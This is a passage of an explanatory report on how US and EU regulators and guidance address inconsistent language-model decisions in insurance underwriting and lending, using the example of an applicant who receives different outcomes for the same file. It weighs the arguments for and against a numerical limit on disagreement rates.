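- In Exhibit B, it describes its programme of controls, including how it finds and corrects errors and whether people independent of the developers test its models.
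- In Exhibit C, it gives details of each high-risk model, including the date of the last test and how it checks for drift, inaccuracy and unfair discrimination.
- In Exhibit D, it lists the kinds of data its models use and where they come from.

States do not have to use the exhibits. Regulators who do can choose which ones to send, and can stop after Exhibit A if an insurer uses little AI. The exhibits' instructions say that the questions about an insurer's programme create no new requirements, but an insurer that receives the exhibits during an examination will normally still have to answer, because the state's examination powers apply.

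No exhibit requires an insurer to run the same file twice, test a paraphrase of it or report a disagreement rate. An insurer could include such results in Exhibit C, where it discusses its testing, but it could also complete the form without having them. The definition of drift covers a decline in performance as new data move away from the training data, so it wouldn't apply if Ben got two different premiums on the same afternoon.

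The detailed questions might not cover some language models. Under the draft, a model has direct consumer impact if it makes a decision or suggests one to a person. The draft classes a system that only provides information as "support", so a model that summarises Ben's medical file for an underwriter might not count as having direct impact, even if it leaves out his hospital stay on some runs. The insurer also sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk. Exhibit D lists voice analysis, social media and aerial photographs, but not an applicant's own writing, unless a regulator adds it.

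The draft defines materiality as a dollar amount large enough to affect an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. If a model overcharged 1,400 customers by $18 a month, the total of about $302,000 a year could be immaterial to a large insurer even though the overcharge matters to each customer. Counting models with direct consumer impact in separate columns reduces this problem, provided the regulator doesn't set the threshold too high.

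Version 5.0 is nevertheless more useful on language models than what came before. An earlier draft, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, counted all of an insurer's models in each area together. The newer exhibit separates generative and agentic models from conventional formulas and other machine learning. A regulator can now see at once whether a language model is used in underwriting, and ask for repeat tests if it is.

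At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best gave a more demanding description of good evidence, though not as a formal standard. For generative AI, he would look for proof that the insurer retests the system after a vendor's update and reviews its output more closely when more is at stake. He also suggested asking for a real case in which a person challenged and changed a result. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to action. In one of his examples, a problem with a claims tool starts as an operational issue but becomes a regulatory one if consumers "are treated inconsistently".

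### The pilot and the planned vote

Twelve states piloted the questionnaires from March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately. The states met almost weekly to compare experiences, and surveyed the insurers that took part. States could still take other action on AI during the pilot (NAIC, 2026).

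Industry trade groups heavily criticised the project before it began, according to Hilton's report from the NAIC's December 2025 meeting, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. After comments about the document's scope, the working group later added text stating that existing examination handbooks take priority and determine which companies receive questions. It also expanded its explanation of materiality and allowed insurers to submit an inventory they already had instead of completing Exhibit A.

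These changes are reasonable if the aim is to avoid asking for the same information twice, but they do nothing for consistency, because an inventory records only a model's existence and purpose. At modest cost, an insurer could add repeat tests of its few models that affect customers, and a regulator would learn more from the results than from more written policy.

The working group planned two more drafts and then a vote at the NAIC's last meeting of the year. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) listed that meeting for November 14–17 in Dallas. A published record of the result is hard to find, and any adopted text may differ from version 5.0. Adoption would give the states a common questionnaire, but each state would decide whether to use it.

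### Colorado and California

Colorado has gone further than the NAIC by writing binding regulations under its 2021 law on insurance algorithms. Life insurers have had to maintain and report on a system of controls since late 2023, and the state extended the regulation to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must document how they test for unfair discrimination linked to traits such as race, and what they do about the results.

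The regulation covers outside consumer data, such as credit or purchase records, and the algorithms that use it, so it may not cover a language model that reads only Ben's application letter. Even where it applies, it addresses unequal treatment of groups, so an insurer could comply while using a model that gives Ben a different answer each time.

Colorado also proposed a numerical threshold, which is rare. A 2023 draft testing rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race and compare approval rates between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would have triggered further tests to find the cause, but would not automatically have been illegal.

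California's insurance department is still collecting information about insurers' use of AI. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the department has sent insurers a survey about their AI systems, controls and vendors, with answers due on December 30, 2026. A public online workshop on December 15 will cover fairness, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for technology they buy. The department will then decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance.

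### US banking guidance and the gap for language models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing models that applied to US banks for fifteen years. The guidance advised banks to check, where appropriate, how small changes in a model's inputs affected its output, because unexpectedly large effects could indicate an unstable model. A bank could have applied that advice directly to Ana's and Ben's letters.

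On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) recommends testing models before use, comparing their predictions with real outcomes and monitoring them afterwards. Its sections on testing and validation include nothing like the advice about small changes. Comparing predictions with outcomes wouldn't help Ben either, because a declined loan has no outcome to compare.

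A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls using their own risk management practices. The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

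Under this exclusion, if a language model extracts the facts from Ben's letter and a statistical scorecard uses them, the guidance covers only the scorecard. If a simple fixed rule with no statistical basis replaces the scorecard, the guidance covers neither part, because its definition of a model also leaves out such rules. Where there is a scorecard, an examiner could still treat a wrong fact as a problem with its inputs, because the guidance lists input quality among the sources of risk.

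The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency's bulletin on the change, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The OCC said in the bulletin that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. That request did not appear to have been published by early December.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, instead introduced a framework for the agency's own examiners to use when assessing how banks use AI. The framework covers ordinary AI systems, because a recent executive order had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at. According to a footnote, the framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left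 out.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a model that can decline Ben deserves closer attention than one that writes the bank's newsletters. The framework has separate components on testing, performance monitoring and human control, so an examiner could reasonably use it to ask for repeated runs.

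The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC mentions consistency mainly as a benefit, saying that AI can help banks serve customers "faster and more consistently". A bank would need to test this claim before relying on it for a language model that reads free text.

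Federal regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes a common set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may now use at state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. Neither development changes lenders' duties to applicants under ECOA, which include giving accurate reasons for a refusal.

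### The EU's AI Act and EIOPA's opinion

The EU's AI Act is binding law. The high-risk uses it lists include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. A system that only does a narrow preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their finances.

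Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This requirement covers the system's overall performance, not whether it treats people consistently. Suppose a lender runs the same 1,000 files in January and February, and the system gets 80% right each time. Its accuracy is unchanged, but if the 200 errors fall on entirely different people each month, 400 applicants get a different answer in February than they did in January.

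Ben has a better argument under another part of the article, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings. Conflicting answers to the same file look like an inconsistency within the system. A lender could reply that the duty is about preventing breakdowns, and that "as possible" allows for some variation in a technology whose outputs are known to vary. There is no agreed test for either reading. The Act sets no figure for accuracy and leaves much of the detail to technical standards that European bodies are still developing.

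The main duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or puts its name to it. A lender that turns a general language model into a credit assessor is likely to become the provider of that new system, even if it rents the underlying model. It would then have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, keep technical documentation and make sure the system records its operations automatically. An auditor could use those records to find Ben's file and run it again, if the same version of the model was still available.

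These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2, 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were running late. Lenders may therefore not have to comply with Article 15 until then.

In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion on insurance uses of AI that the Act doesn't class as high-risk. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new requirements. It covers fairness, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the opinion, insurers should scale their controls to the risk, choose suitable performance measures, and keep records that make results traceable. A disagreement rate could be one of those measures, but the opinion doesn't specify one.

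### Whether any rule sets a limit

| Text | What it asks for | Does it bind firms? | What a firm would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Lawful, non-arbitrary decisions, with repeatability as a suggested check | The statutes behind it do | A written programme and test records |
| NAIC supplement, version 5.0 | Documentation of models, tests and data | It adds no requirements, but examiners can demand answers | Completed exhibits and an inventory |
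| Colorado's insurance regulation | Controls against unfair discrimination | Yes | Reports to the state and test results |
| US model risk guidance of April 2026 | Validation and monitoring of conventional models | No | Validation reports |
| OCC framework | Controls that match the consequences | No | Records of purpose, testing and human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Yes, once it applies | Technical documents, stated accuracy and logs |
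| EIOPA's opinion | Fairness, accuracy and robustness in proportion to risk | No new duties | Performance measures and traceable records |

None of these texts sets a maximum disagreement rate for firms or requires them to run repeat or paraphrase tests. The bulletin comes closest by mentioning repeatability. An insurer in a state that has issued it would find it awkward to explain why it had never run the same file twice.

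### Arguments for a numerical limit

A limit on inconsistency would force firms to measure something that customers can't see. Ben knows his own result but not Ana's, and the lender is unlikely to let him submit his file 50 times to see whether the result changes, though the lender could easily run that test itself. The current documents allow a firm to avoid discovering awkward results by not testing for them. It could no longer do so if regulators required a figure.

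A published figure for acceptable disagreement would also make the existing law easier to apply. An insurer that finds a 2% disagreement rate has no official guide to whether that is a minor fault or a general business practice. With a published figure, insurers would know the standard in advance and a regulator could compare them. The figure could be strict for identical text, because an insurer can store its answers or use software that removes run-to-run variation.

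### Arguments against one

The same model can produce very different disagreement rates for different lenders. Suppose borderline applicants get conflicting answers half the time, and everyone else always gets the same answer. A lender with 2% borderline applicants would have a disagreement rate of 1%, and a lender with 20% would have a rate of 10%. Only the second lender would exceed a 3% limit, and the reason may be only that it serves more people with short credit histories. Its easiest way to comply would be to decline all of them.

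Firms could also meet a limit in ways that don't help customers. A lender that stores and reuses every answer would have a perfect repeat rate, but Ben would still get the worse result because of how he writes. Testing paraphrases would close that loophole but lead to disputes over who writes them, since Priest found that the choice of rewriting model mattered far more than the style it was imitating. Developers could train their models to do well on a standard set of test letters if regulators published it, but firms couldn't check their own compliance beforehand if regulators kept it secret.

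Unless the tests were large, some firms would pass or fail by chance. Under a 1% limit, for example, a firm might fail if more than 10 of 1,000 pairs disagreed. A system with a true disagreement rate of 0.8% would then fail about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time. With 10,000 pairs and a limit of 100 disagreements, the first system would fail only about 1% of the time and the second would almost never pass, but a small lender may not have 10,000 suitable files.

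A tolerance of 1% also raises a legal objection. An insurer could use it as a defence when a customer in that 1% complains, although the statutes on risk classes contain no such allowance. A limit that applied only to AI might also push insurers back towards human underwriters, whose prices for the same case can differ by far more without anyone measuring the differences.

Most of these objections concern a single pass mark and are weaker against a duty to test and report. A regulator could require separate inconsistency rates for repeated and reworded files, and for applicants near the cutoff and everyone else. It could also require a check that the system still responds to important facts. A high rate would lead to questions, as the five-point gap would have under Colorado's draft. The lender with many borderline applicants could explain its 10% rate and would have no reason to reject them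 all. The case for a firm limit is stronger for insurers, at least on identical text, because of the same-class rule.
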